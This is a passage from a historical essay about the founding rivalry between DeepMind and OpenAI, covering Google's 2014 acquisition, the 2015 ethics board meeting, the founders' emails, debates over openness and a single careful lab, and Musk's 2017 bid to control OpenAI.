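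Musk heard about the deal at the end of 2013 and tried to stop it. He and his friend Luke Nosek, an investor, looked for money to buy DeepMind themselves. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to persuade Hassabis. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry." Hassabis turned them down, which Mallaby attributes to Musk's lack of serious computing power at the time. Google's acquisition became public in January 2014. Accounts conflict over which buyer would have given DeepMind more freedom to run itself.

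The best evidence of what Musk objected to at this stage is his own words, in which he named Page as the problem. His remedy was to own the same lab himself, which would have left AI just as concentrated. Mallaby writes that if Musk couldn't build AI himself, he wanted nobody to build it. Musk also began calling Hassabis an evil genius, citing Hassabis's earlier work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

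A quarrel at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley helps explain his distrust of Page. Musk said that machines might wipe out humanity. Page thought that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Isaacson dates the party to 2013, in which case the quarrel would help explain Musk's counterbid for DeepMind. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, date it to July 2015, a year and a half after the sale. If the later date is right, the quarrel cannot explain the counterbid, and it happened about a month before Musk hosted DeepMind's board. The two men had argued about AI many times, though, and Musk may well have distrusted Page before the party.

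### The meeting at SpaceX

DeepMind's demand for an ethics board became public almost as soon as the sale did. In February 2014, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind enough to insist on one, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. Hassabis played the matter down. "We're still playing Atari games currently," he said in an interview quoted by 9to5Google, referring to the system that had impressed Page. But by asking for a special board to control its product, DeepMind was in effect telling people that it expected the product to become very powerful.

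The board took more than a year and a half to meet, but Musk still had some contact with DeepMind in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's programme for a January 2015 conference lists him as a speaker in a session on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg on the panel. Bostrom, whose term Mallaby uses for Hassabis's hope, spoke in the same session, and Yudkowsky was also on the panel.

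The meeting took place on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. The fullest account is *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the longer text of the New York Times investigation, carried by ABS News Service. Google sent Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The other guests included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders told the group that they were pushing ahead with their work and knew it carried serious risks.

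Mustafa Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned about disinformation and predicted that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google. He argued that the company would have to share its wealth by helping to provide a universal basic income. Musk agreed, but Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. This was the board's last meeting.

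OpenAI was announced four months later, with Musk as its main backer and Hoffman among the people pledging money. Hassabis was furious. In Mallaby's account, DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith, and they listened to its plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross him." Mallaby writes that for people who believed in a single lab, OpenAI's founding was like the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden.

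Musk explains OpenAI's origins quite differently. He told Isaacson that he had concluded the safety council was basically bullshit. In Isaacson's account, he then turned to dinners about how to counter Google and a meeting with President Obama. Musk gave another explanation under oath in 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'". He also testified that he had wanted the opposite of Google, by which he meant an open-source non-profit. Neither account mentions a plan by Hassabis to gather everyone into one lab. But Musk had a case to win at the trial, and an insult from Page makes a better story than a rejected bid for DeepMind, so his testimony can't rule out the plan as a motive.

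The dates don't fully fit either side's story. Isaacson puts the safety council before the Obama meeting in May 2015, which is impossible if the council first met in August. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages, shows Altman already suggesting a new AI lab to Musk in May, before the SpaceX meeting. That meeting therefore probably didn't give Musk the idea of competing. The earlier date also strengthens Hassabis's complaint about bad faith, because Musk would have been listening to DeepMind's confidential plans while discussing a possible rival.

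It is hard to judge how much Musk learned at the meeting. The reported parts were about jobs and disinformation, which would have been of little use to a competitor. DeepMind's account of its own work might have been more useful, if only because it showed how confident the leading lab was. But Musk also saw that Google's leaders dismissed concerns he shared. That alone could have persuaded him not to leave AI to them, even if nobody had mentioned the idea of a single lab.

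Hassabis's break with Hoffman can't have been complete. When DeepMind later tried to leave Google, Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Hoffman to help pay for it.

### A careful leader inside Google

After Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, anyone who supported its plan for a single careful lab had to trust Google as well as the founders' judgement. Google's leaders had just told the ethics board that they weren't very worried. The company also had a business to protect, and it controlled the money, the computers and ultimately the founders' jobs, so someone could admire Hassabis and still think his lab was now the wrong leader.

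The board was supposed to deal with this problem, but nobody outside could tell whether it was working. Nature World News (2016) reported in December that its membership was still secret. A reporter had asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, and he said he had asked Page exactly that. He also said that the risks the board was meant to handle were decades away. By that December, the board had not met for 16 months.

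DeepMind was more open about the oversight of its health projects than of AGI. According to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, the company had set up a second board to oversee the health projects, including its work with British hospitals. The board's members were public and included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. It first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. The AGI board had no public member list, meeting schedule or annual statement, although the founders considered AGI far more dangerous.

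Metz and colleagues report that DeepMind's founders grew increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and tried to break away in 2017. Google responded by raising pay and stock awards for the founders and their staff, who stayed. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book, lawyers and bankers worked for three years to make Google let DeepMind go, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion to support it as an independent company.

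The founders wanted to leave Google and found that they couldn't, which suggests that the safeguards were weak but doesn't prove that they were worthless. The founders had other reasons to want their company back, including Hassabis's wish to run it as he liked, and there is no known case in this period of Google overruling them on a question of AGI safety. But they had negotiated the safeguards and knew better than anyone how much protection they gave. They would have had less need to leave if an independent board had really controlled DeepMind's most dangerous technology.

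Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google came to spend nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion pledge would have lasted little more than a year. To lead the field, a careful lab needs a very rich owner or funder, and few of these will pay for years of research without wanting some control over it.

The limits of DeepMind's independence became clearer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby, adding that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on his lawn. Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page at Google, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of catching up. A secluded group of scientists who could take as long as they needed had become the team Google relied on to win. By Mallaby's reckoning, the merged lab overtook OpenAI within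 two and a half years. Hassabis still disliked the situation, and told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe.

### The race that some people hoped to avoid

In the best-known account of how the plan failed, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled in 2023 that people working on AI alignment in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so they planned to let it go slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Alexander wrote that Musk "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave" when he founded OpenAI.

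Hassabis wanted the best researchers to join him, whereas the people Alexander describes mainly wanted everyone else to leave DeepMind alone. Their version required less of DeepMind's competitors but gave them no reason to agree. A company that stayed out would get only a promise that somebody else was being careful, while a researcher who joined the secluded centre would at least have had a part in the work.

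It also isn't clear how many people shared the hope. Even MIRI's leaders didn't agree in 2013 that the careful project should be someone else's. One of Alexander's readers asked who "everyone" was supposed to be, since it didn't include Nvidia, the big technology companies or academia. He thought people worried about AI risk greatly overestimated how well known they had been.

Large companies were competing for AI researchers before OpenAI was founded in 2015. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all bid for Hinton's team in 2012. By the end of 2013, according to ABS News Service's text, Zuckerberg had hired the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun to run a new lab at Facebook and was personally interviewing researchers in a hotel suite at Lake Tahoe. None of these companies had agreed to leave the field to DeepMind, and there is no sign that anyone had asked them to. They weren't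 yet openly racing to build AGI, which is why Mallaby calls OpenAI DeepMind's first rival. A plan for one careful lab might have survived a few years of companies competing over image recognition, but it would have had a much harder time once any of them decided that AGI was close.

Alexander argued that OpenAI had brought the danger nearer. He pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved its estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Even a justified change wouldn't measure OpenAI's effect. OpenAI's results attracted more money to the field, but they also showed people that the technology was easier to build than they had thought, which would change forecasts even if development hadn't sped up. Another reader doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than 12 months.

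Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind was "super chill" about OpenAI in 2015 and 2016. It had tried hard to stop the researcher Ilya Sutskever from leaving Google to join OpenAI, but it was far ahead and stayed fairly relaxed until ChatGPT came out. So for roughly seven years after he lost his hope of a single lab, Hassabis felt little pressure to hurry.

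## The founding of OpenAI

Hassabis believed that two guests had listened to DeepMind's plans and then betrayed it by creating OpenAI. The founders' emails suggest an earlier and less personal origin. Many of them became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* lists them in date order. Each side chose what to release, and OpenAI (2024) published its selection under the headline *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

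### A Manhattan Project of their own

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He guessed it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would be paid as if they had joined a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

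Altman made the careful-leader argument for a different leader. He started from the claim that AI can't be stopped, concluded that it matters who develops it first, and proposed gathering the best people into one project so that the right group would. Hassabis had made the same wartime comparison. Altman objected to Google being ahead, without explaining why, but not to one project being ahead of the rest. He didn't mention Hassabis or any plan for a single lab.

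On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The new lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman thought the safest future was one in which many people held this power. The project would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

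Under Altman's plan, five people, at least four of them billionaires who had made their money in technology, would have decided what to do with the first general AI whenever the right use was in doubt. Altman did consider conflicts of interest. The researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built, and whoever ran the team probably wouldn't sit on the governing group. But nobody outside the five could have overruled them. Altman wanted to distribute the use of the technology once it existed, but he seems to have been comfortable with a small group building it and deciding how to share it.

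He also had a letter about regulation ready or nearly ready, and suggested waiting to release it until the project was under way. He could then present it as coming from someone who was building AI and had been considering what limits the world needed. The founders would therefore create a new competitor before asking for regulation.

Altman and Musk had agreed on the outline of a rival lab seven weeks before Musk hosted DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX. By November the governing group had shrunk to Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk did not object to giving three or five people this veto. He complained that the draft made the lab sound like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and that combining a non-profit salary with Y Combinator stock muddied people's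 incentives. He thought an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

### The launch

The founders privately planned to build the first general AI, but they still had to explain their purpose to researchers who could earn more elsewhere. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk on 22 November that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and move the conversation toward humanity winning rather than any particular company. He added that this was the best way to make OpenAI a leading research institution. Musk liked the draft announcement but wanted it to include a figure much larger than $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever nobody else provided.

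The clearest objection to concentration before the launch is in two drafts of the announcement's opening, both written on 8 December. Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI technology as broadly as possible so that the power of digital intelligence was "not overly concentrated". An hour later Altman sent back a version in which AI should be an extension of individual human wills and not "concentrated in the hands of the few".

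This sounds like a direct answer to anyone who wanted a single lab, and both men may well have meant it. But Musk wrote in the same email that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and his draft told readers that the pay would be low compared with other offers. With lower pay, the lab needed a cause to attract researchers. The drafts are therefore good evidence of what the founders thought would inspire researchers, but weaker evidence of why they had started a lab six months earlier.

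Musk and Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). Musk said that some people wanted many AIs and others a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman said AI should be freely available to everyone, rather than one entity a million times more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said that anything the group developed would be available to all. When Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor, but a single dominant AI could go wrong with nothing to counteract it.

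Altman's worry here is close to Bostrom's warning about putting all the eggs in one basket. But Altman was worried about a world with one supreme AI, and a world can have one leading lab without having one supreme AI. Altman's private plan also differed from his public promise. In June he told Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what to withhold, and in November he wanted a board that could block a release. In December he promised Levy that everyone would get everything.

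On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill it. He wrote that DeepMind's people were cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's main academic conference, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers.

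Altman was passing on a rumour, and the emails don't record what, if anything, DeepMind then offered. The only DeepMind figure in them is $250,000 a year for John Schulman, who thought he could easily get $300,000. That is not massive compared with what OpenAI was paying. Mallaby's description of a relaxed DeepMind also fits poorly with Altman's talk of war. Still, OpenAI's founders believed they were under attack and spent accordingly, at a time when neither lab had built anything dangerous. That afternoon, Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

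### The warning about openness

Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Musk received an email congratulating him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and warning him that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is blacked out in the published copies, but many readers take it to be Hassabis. The sender had seen Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews, and wrote that it would not "somehow magically solve the safety problem". If the sender was Hassabis, he had reason to welcome openness, because DeepMind could have read a competitor's published research for free. He also had reason to oppose it, because openness was one of OpenAI's best arguments when it competed with DeepMind for recruits.

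The email referred Musk to *Should AI Be Open?* for the details. Scott Alexander had published it six days after OpenAI's launch. Alexander replaced Levy's Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests is faster, he wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the smartest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving her an advantage.

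Alexander thought open-source AI would undermine the plan of letting a careful leader develop AI first. In his example, Dr. Good might work out all the principles of superintelligence and wisely wait before building one. But if she published what she knew, Dr. Amoral could download it and run it on a bigger computer without waiting. Alexander wrote that publishing everything lets the most careless person in the world determine how fast AI develops.

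Alexander accepted that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, publishing it stops anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only copy. But he thought OpenAI's founders seemed to be giving up safety for protection against dangers that were much smaller or that openness wouldn't fix. A company that dominated slow-moving AI might resemble Microsoft when people feared Windows, a problem competitors had dealt with. If a company grew too powerful, the government could break it up. If an AI could overpower a government before anyone noticed, that would be a hard takeoff, in which giving everyone the plans would be the worst thing to do. Even Larry Page ruling the world seemed to Alexander far less bad than human extinction.

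Alexander acknowledged that his case depends heavily on a hard takeoff and on AI being difficult to control. He was also quick to trust governments to notice a dangerous concentration of power in time. But Sutskever, who would become OpenAI's chief scientist, didn't contest the main point when he replied within an hour of Musk forwarding the warning. He wrote that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing the right strategy for recruitment in the short term and possibly the medium term, and Musk answered the whole email with "Yup".

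Sutskever's reply moved OpenAI much closer to the position OpenAI was supposed to oppose. A lab that shares its early work, attracts the best people by doing so, and stops sharing as AGI approaches will end as a single group trusting itself with dangerous knowledge. The reply also did not address Alexander's hardest case, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. A policy of closing up as AGI approaches only works if the lab can tell that AGI is near, and the lab cannot take back what it has already published.

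OpenAI soon became more careful in public too. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether the lab was giving away all its research. He wrote that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He still argued that many agents of similar ability could hold a bad one in check, and Musk approved the answers.

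### "One mind to rule the world"

An exchange about salaries is the most direct evidence that a founder was reacting to the idea of one leader. On 21 February 2016, Brockman asked Musk how far OpenAI should go to match other labs' offers. Musk answered that they should go higher, because OpenAI would lose to DeepMind unless it got the best people in the world. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy."

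Musk objected to a philosophy of concentrating AI development and attributed it to DeepMind in particular. He was writing privately to two colleagues who already agreed with him about the competition, so he had less reason to posture than in a press release. He had also invested in DeepMind, tried to buy it and hosted its board, which gave him many chances to hear what Hassabis hoped for.

But he wrote this ten weeks after the launch and nearly nine months after Altman's first email. By then he had spent the winter competing with DeepMind for staff, and competition tends to lower people's opinion of a rival's philosophy. His wording is also ambiguous. "One mind" could mean a single lab under Hassabis or a single superintelligence, or it could just be a pun on the company's name. A single superintelligence would fit what he and Altman had told Levy in December, while a single lab would fit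 Daniel Kokotajlo's much later claim, reported by Windows Central, that OpenAI began as a counterweight to Hassabis.

Three days before the salary exchange, Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and he wanted to give the company a high sense of urgency. Sutskever replied that nobody could yet build human-level AI because the field lacked key ideas. He listed several unsolved problems, including language, which he said they were doing pretty badly at. Musk's rule would produce a race even against a slow-moving lab, because someone who always overestimates a rival will always feel the need to hurry.

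Musk's earliest explicit statement of why he founded OpenAI dates from April 2016, four months after the launch. Mark Zuckerberg had called his fears about AI "hysterical", and a New York Times journalist wanted a response. Musk wrote to his chief of staff, Sam Teller, that people should approach AI with caution and make sure its power was "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." The statement is about concentration of power in general, but he wrote it for a newspaper in reply to an insult, and by then his wording was close to OpenAI's official language.

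Musk's account at the 2026 trial was different again. He traced OpenAI to Page calling him a speciesist, and said he had wanted an open-source non-profit as the opposite of Google. But his emails show that in November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it, and in January 2016 he agreed in one word that OpenAI could stop sharing its science. Brockman reported in 2017 that Musk still thought the non-profit had been right at the start. Musk may have changed his mind more than once, or he may never have cared much about the legal form. Either way, his testimony made the founding sound simpler than it was, and its emphasis on a non-profit suited the case he was bringing.

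In May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. They therefore never had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared plan to keep OpenAI a non-profit, or why anyone had wanted a new lab. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers. Musk said he would appeal, but a ruling about the filing deadline wouldn't answer these questions about 2015 either.

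Musk's explanations show a consistent distrust of the people who were ahead in AI. At the end of 2013 he didn't want Page to control it. In December 2015 he didn't want its power concentrated, in February 2016 he didn't want DeepMind to win, and in April he didn't want any one company or person in control. He was much less consistent about whether one group should be ahead at all. He had tried to buy the leading lab himself, and then agreed to a five-person body with himself on it. His 2017 dispute with his co-founders over who would control OpenAI makes it even harder to see him as opposed to concentration on principle.

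Nothing Altman wrote before the founding suggests that he knew of Hassabis's hope for a single lab. He did know that Google owned DeepMind, and he had absorbed the broader warning that AI would be momentous and perhaps worth stopping. If a proposal for one careful leader influenced him, it did so by persuading him that AI development should have such a leader.

### The charge that OpenAI wrecked cooperation

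Yudkowsky made the harshest accusation against OpenAI's founders, writing on Twitter in 2021 that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its participants had done in their lives mattered by comparison. He thought it had destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation. He objected to the message as well as the extra lab. In his metaphor, people had begun arguing over which monkey gets the poison banana, when they should have been asking whether anyone could safely eat it.

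Hoffman had set out a fuller version of the case in 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that DeepMind used to have a lead comfortable enough to let it stop and check its work if it came close to something dangerous. OpenAI was now widely seen as a credible close competitor, which in his view made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. OpenAI's published results would also help create other competitors, who might care less about safety than either of them. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI shortened the leader's lead, and the quarrel over recruits probably increased the enmity.

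Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was doing anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he thought OpenAI would instead do harm by drawing money and attention away from people working on the long-term problem. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had just made its largest grant to date to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. Hoffman had often heard people worried about AI risk try to make a case for OpenAI, but had found nobody who would defend the original idea as their own opinion.

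His worry about the lead looks premature for 2017, because DeepMind stayed relaxed for another five years. If OpenAI took away DeepMind's freedom to go slowly, it did so mostly after releasing ChatGPT. But the worry was not necessarily wrong, since the leading labs were only months apart by the time they had systems that called for care.

Yudkowsky's charge holds only if there was cooperation to destroy, and there wasn't much. Google had accepted an ethics board that met only once, and no company had promised to hold anything back. In the online discussion of Yudkowsky's post, some people doubted that cooperation would have made progress in the next six years even without OpenAI. Others answered that two leading labs are much harder to coordinate than one, even if more labs would have appeared eventually.

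OpenAI's defenders also pointed to its safety research. It had employed Paul Christiano, whom Hoffman himself considered one of the most careful thinkers on the subject, and who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but only a limited amount, because Christiano and his colleagues could probably have found jobs at DeepMind, and many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left by the time Yudkowsky wrote.

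Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, partly defended the company in a 2022 post on common misconceptions about it. He wrote that its leaders did care about reducing the risk of human extinction and that disagreements about its strategy were largely about facts. He also thought that OpenAI should put more of its effort into alignment. Hilton was describing the company seven years after its founding, so his defence against the charge of indifference could not answer critics who thought OpenAI should never have been started.

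A more interesting reply defends the openness that Alexander attacked. If competitors always publish, a lab that pauses to work on safety knows it can catch up by reading their papers and will be at most weeks or months behind. If they work in secret, the lab will fear that it is much further behind. Arms-control treaties rely on inspections for a similar reason. Gan's later model gives the idea some formal support, because the race in that model disappears when every lab publishes promptly. But OpenAI's work on how language models improve with scale also encouraged companies that weren't yet competing to start building such models, and it's hard to see how these newcomers make the existing labs safer.

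Some defenders of OpenAI's founding have argued that it was better for a smaller lab to discover how far scaling could go. If DeepMind had found this out first, with access to Google's computers, there might have been less time between the first convincing demonstration and the most dangerous systems. This is plausible, but it assumes that the rest of the industry would have waited for the demonstration and then not sped up in response.

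These arguments often fail to separate the effect of warnings about AI from the effect of proposing a single leader. The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of the effective altruism movement's concern about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the field. Altman has given Yudkowsky similar credit, and both claims are about the warnings. Altman's May email fits these claims well, since someone who had heard only that AI was coming and might be disastrous could have written all of it.

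### Whether a rival would have appeared anyway

When Google bought DeepMind, it already had a strong AI lab, Google Brain. Facebook had bid more for DeepMind and lost, but it had just opened its own lab. If Facebook had won, Google Brain would have been the obvious competitor. Either way, by 2014 two of the richest companies in the world would have been hiring from the same small group of researchers. Even within Google, Hassabis hadn't managed to gather the best people into one lab.

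The salaries that Brockman listed for Musk in February 2016 show how much companies were prepared to pay.

| Researcher | Employer | Yearly pay or offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (verbal offer) | about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current pay) | $800,000, much of it stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current pay) | $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed candidates | Apple (offers) | $550,000 in cash |
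| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000 |
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock |
| New recruits | OpenAI | $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000 |

Some of these offers may have been attempts to outbid OpenAI for people such as Zaremba, who became one of its founders, so OpenAI may have partly caused them. But Tulloch and Goodfellow were already earning these sums in their existing jobs. Brockman thought Apple was "a bit desperate" and that nobody good was accepting its offers. Paying an engineer $800,000 a year suggests that a company intends to compete in the field itself.

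The companies also had more computing power. In a July 2017 email published by OpenAI, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and Sutskever had heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's quotas. These are a competitor's guesses, but even if they were far off, OpenAI had much less hardware than the companies, which made it an unlikely rival to DeepMind.

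It is less clear that the big companies would have aimed at AGI. Zuckerberg told an audience in 2016 that machines would always be subservient unless "we really mess something up", and praised a system for diagnosing skin cancer from a phone. He was spending heavily on AI but apparently didn't believe that superintelligence was at stake. That makes Facebook a doubtful competitor for AGI in 2016, and an unattractive one, because it would have brought money and hardware but very little concern about the risks. People who wanted a careful leader might not have preferred a slightly later race against Facebook to the founding of OpenAI.

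Some evidence also suggests that a race had begun before OpenAI existed. In December 2015, in the week after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander wrote that talking to people in the field had given him the impression of a competition that was heating up, with various teams led by "Dr. Amorals" rushing ahead faster than anyone had expected. OpenAI looked to him like an act of desperation by a "Dr. Good" who could no longer keep up by being careful. In 2023 Alexander blamed Musk for starting the race, recalling a plan to let DeepMind go slowly and accusing Musk of murdering it. His 2015 account repeated other people's impressions and didn't name the teams, but he wrote it when he had no later race to explain, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one calm leader had the field to itself.

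Mallaby tends to think a race was inevitable. At one point in his book he writes, giving either his own view or only Hassabis's, that competition between the United States and China makes it almost impossible to stop the competition among American labs. The reviewer in *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the biography, doubts this, because countries more hostile to each other than these two have agreed on nuclear non-proliferation. The reviewer adds that much of Mallaby's own analysis suggests Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons unrelated to China. The 2015 emails support this point about their motives. Altman and Musk wrote about Google, Facebook and DeepMind, and China doesn't come up in the published messages until July 2017.

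That weakens one argument that the race was inevitable, but it doesn't show that the race could have been avoided. Google and Facebook had enough reason to compete with each other whatever China did, and a treaty between governments is weak evidence that a few ambitious founders would have stayed out of a field because someone asked them to. The reviewer concludes that the single-team plan failed because of the egos that AI attracted, and AI would have attracted them without Altman.

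Individual decisions still affected how and when the race began. According to the same review, DeepMind underestimated the value of scaling its models in about 2019 and fell behind for a while, partly because its leaders dismissed OpenAI's approach as brute force. OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby thinks there was little incentive left to move gradually once consumers had embraced ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, another lab would probably have discovered what large language models could do, but perhaps a year or several years later, and perhaps without releasing one to the public so abruptly.

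The sale of DeepMind to Google may have been the most important of these decisions, because "someone other than Google" was the only reason Altman gave for wanting a new lab. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. If DeepMind had done so in 2013, Altman would have needed a different objection, and Musk would still have been a shareholder in the leading lab. They might have found other reasons to compete, but Google's ownership of the careful leader seems to have provoked them more than the idea of having one.

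OpenAI also depended on Musk more than the general competition for researchers did. He promised to cover any shortfall in its $1 billion of funding, offered to telephone wavering recruits himself, and told Altman on the day of the launch that it was his absolute top priority. Rising salaries and cheap computing made it likely that DeepMind would soon face a serious rival. But a non-profit that paid its founders a fraction of what Facebook offered, and whose leaders expected to surpass human intelligence, also needed a very rich backer who was frightened of DeepMind.

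## Musk's bid to control OpenAI and the founding of xAI

By mid-2017, OpenAI needed much more money than Musk was giving it. Its researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and a single experiment now used thousands of processors. In July, Sutskever guessed that the hardware for AGI would eventually cost up to $10 billion. The founders doubted that a charity could raise that much, so they began negotiating over a company that could take investors.

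The founders wanted this company to beat its competitors. In an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote that the lab should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras would put it far ahead of the competition. A year and a half earlier, OpenAI had promised to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands. The founders then fell out over who would control a company with such a lead.

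### What Musk asked for

In late August, Sutskever and Brockman discussed their terms with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes her summary for Musk. She thought they could accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he put in five to ten hours a week. But they insisted on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread more widely after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go and start a company.

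The talks went on anyway, and a week later Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the equity. According to CTV News, Altman testified in 2026 that an early figure had been 90%. Musk also wanted to be chief executive. By OpenAI's account, he said on one call that he didn't care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

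On 13 September, Musk described the board he wanted. The other three founders would hold three seats and he would appoint four, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 members, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had invited to join was against them, they should probably lose.

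But Musk's plan let him decide whether his control would change. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which meant six votes on a board of seven. As long as Musk's four appointees voted together, the board could not grow without his consent. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but they had no majority to protect.

At the trial, Musk compared the plan to Tesla, where his majority had shrunk to about 15% as other investors joined. OpenAI answered that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but refused to sign a contract to that effect (Bloomberg, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). The September email supports Musk's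 account of his stated intentions, but its voting rule supports the others' point that he could have kept control.

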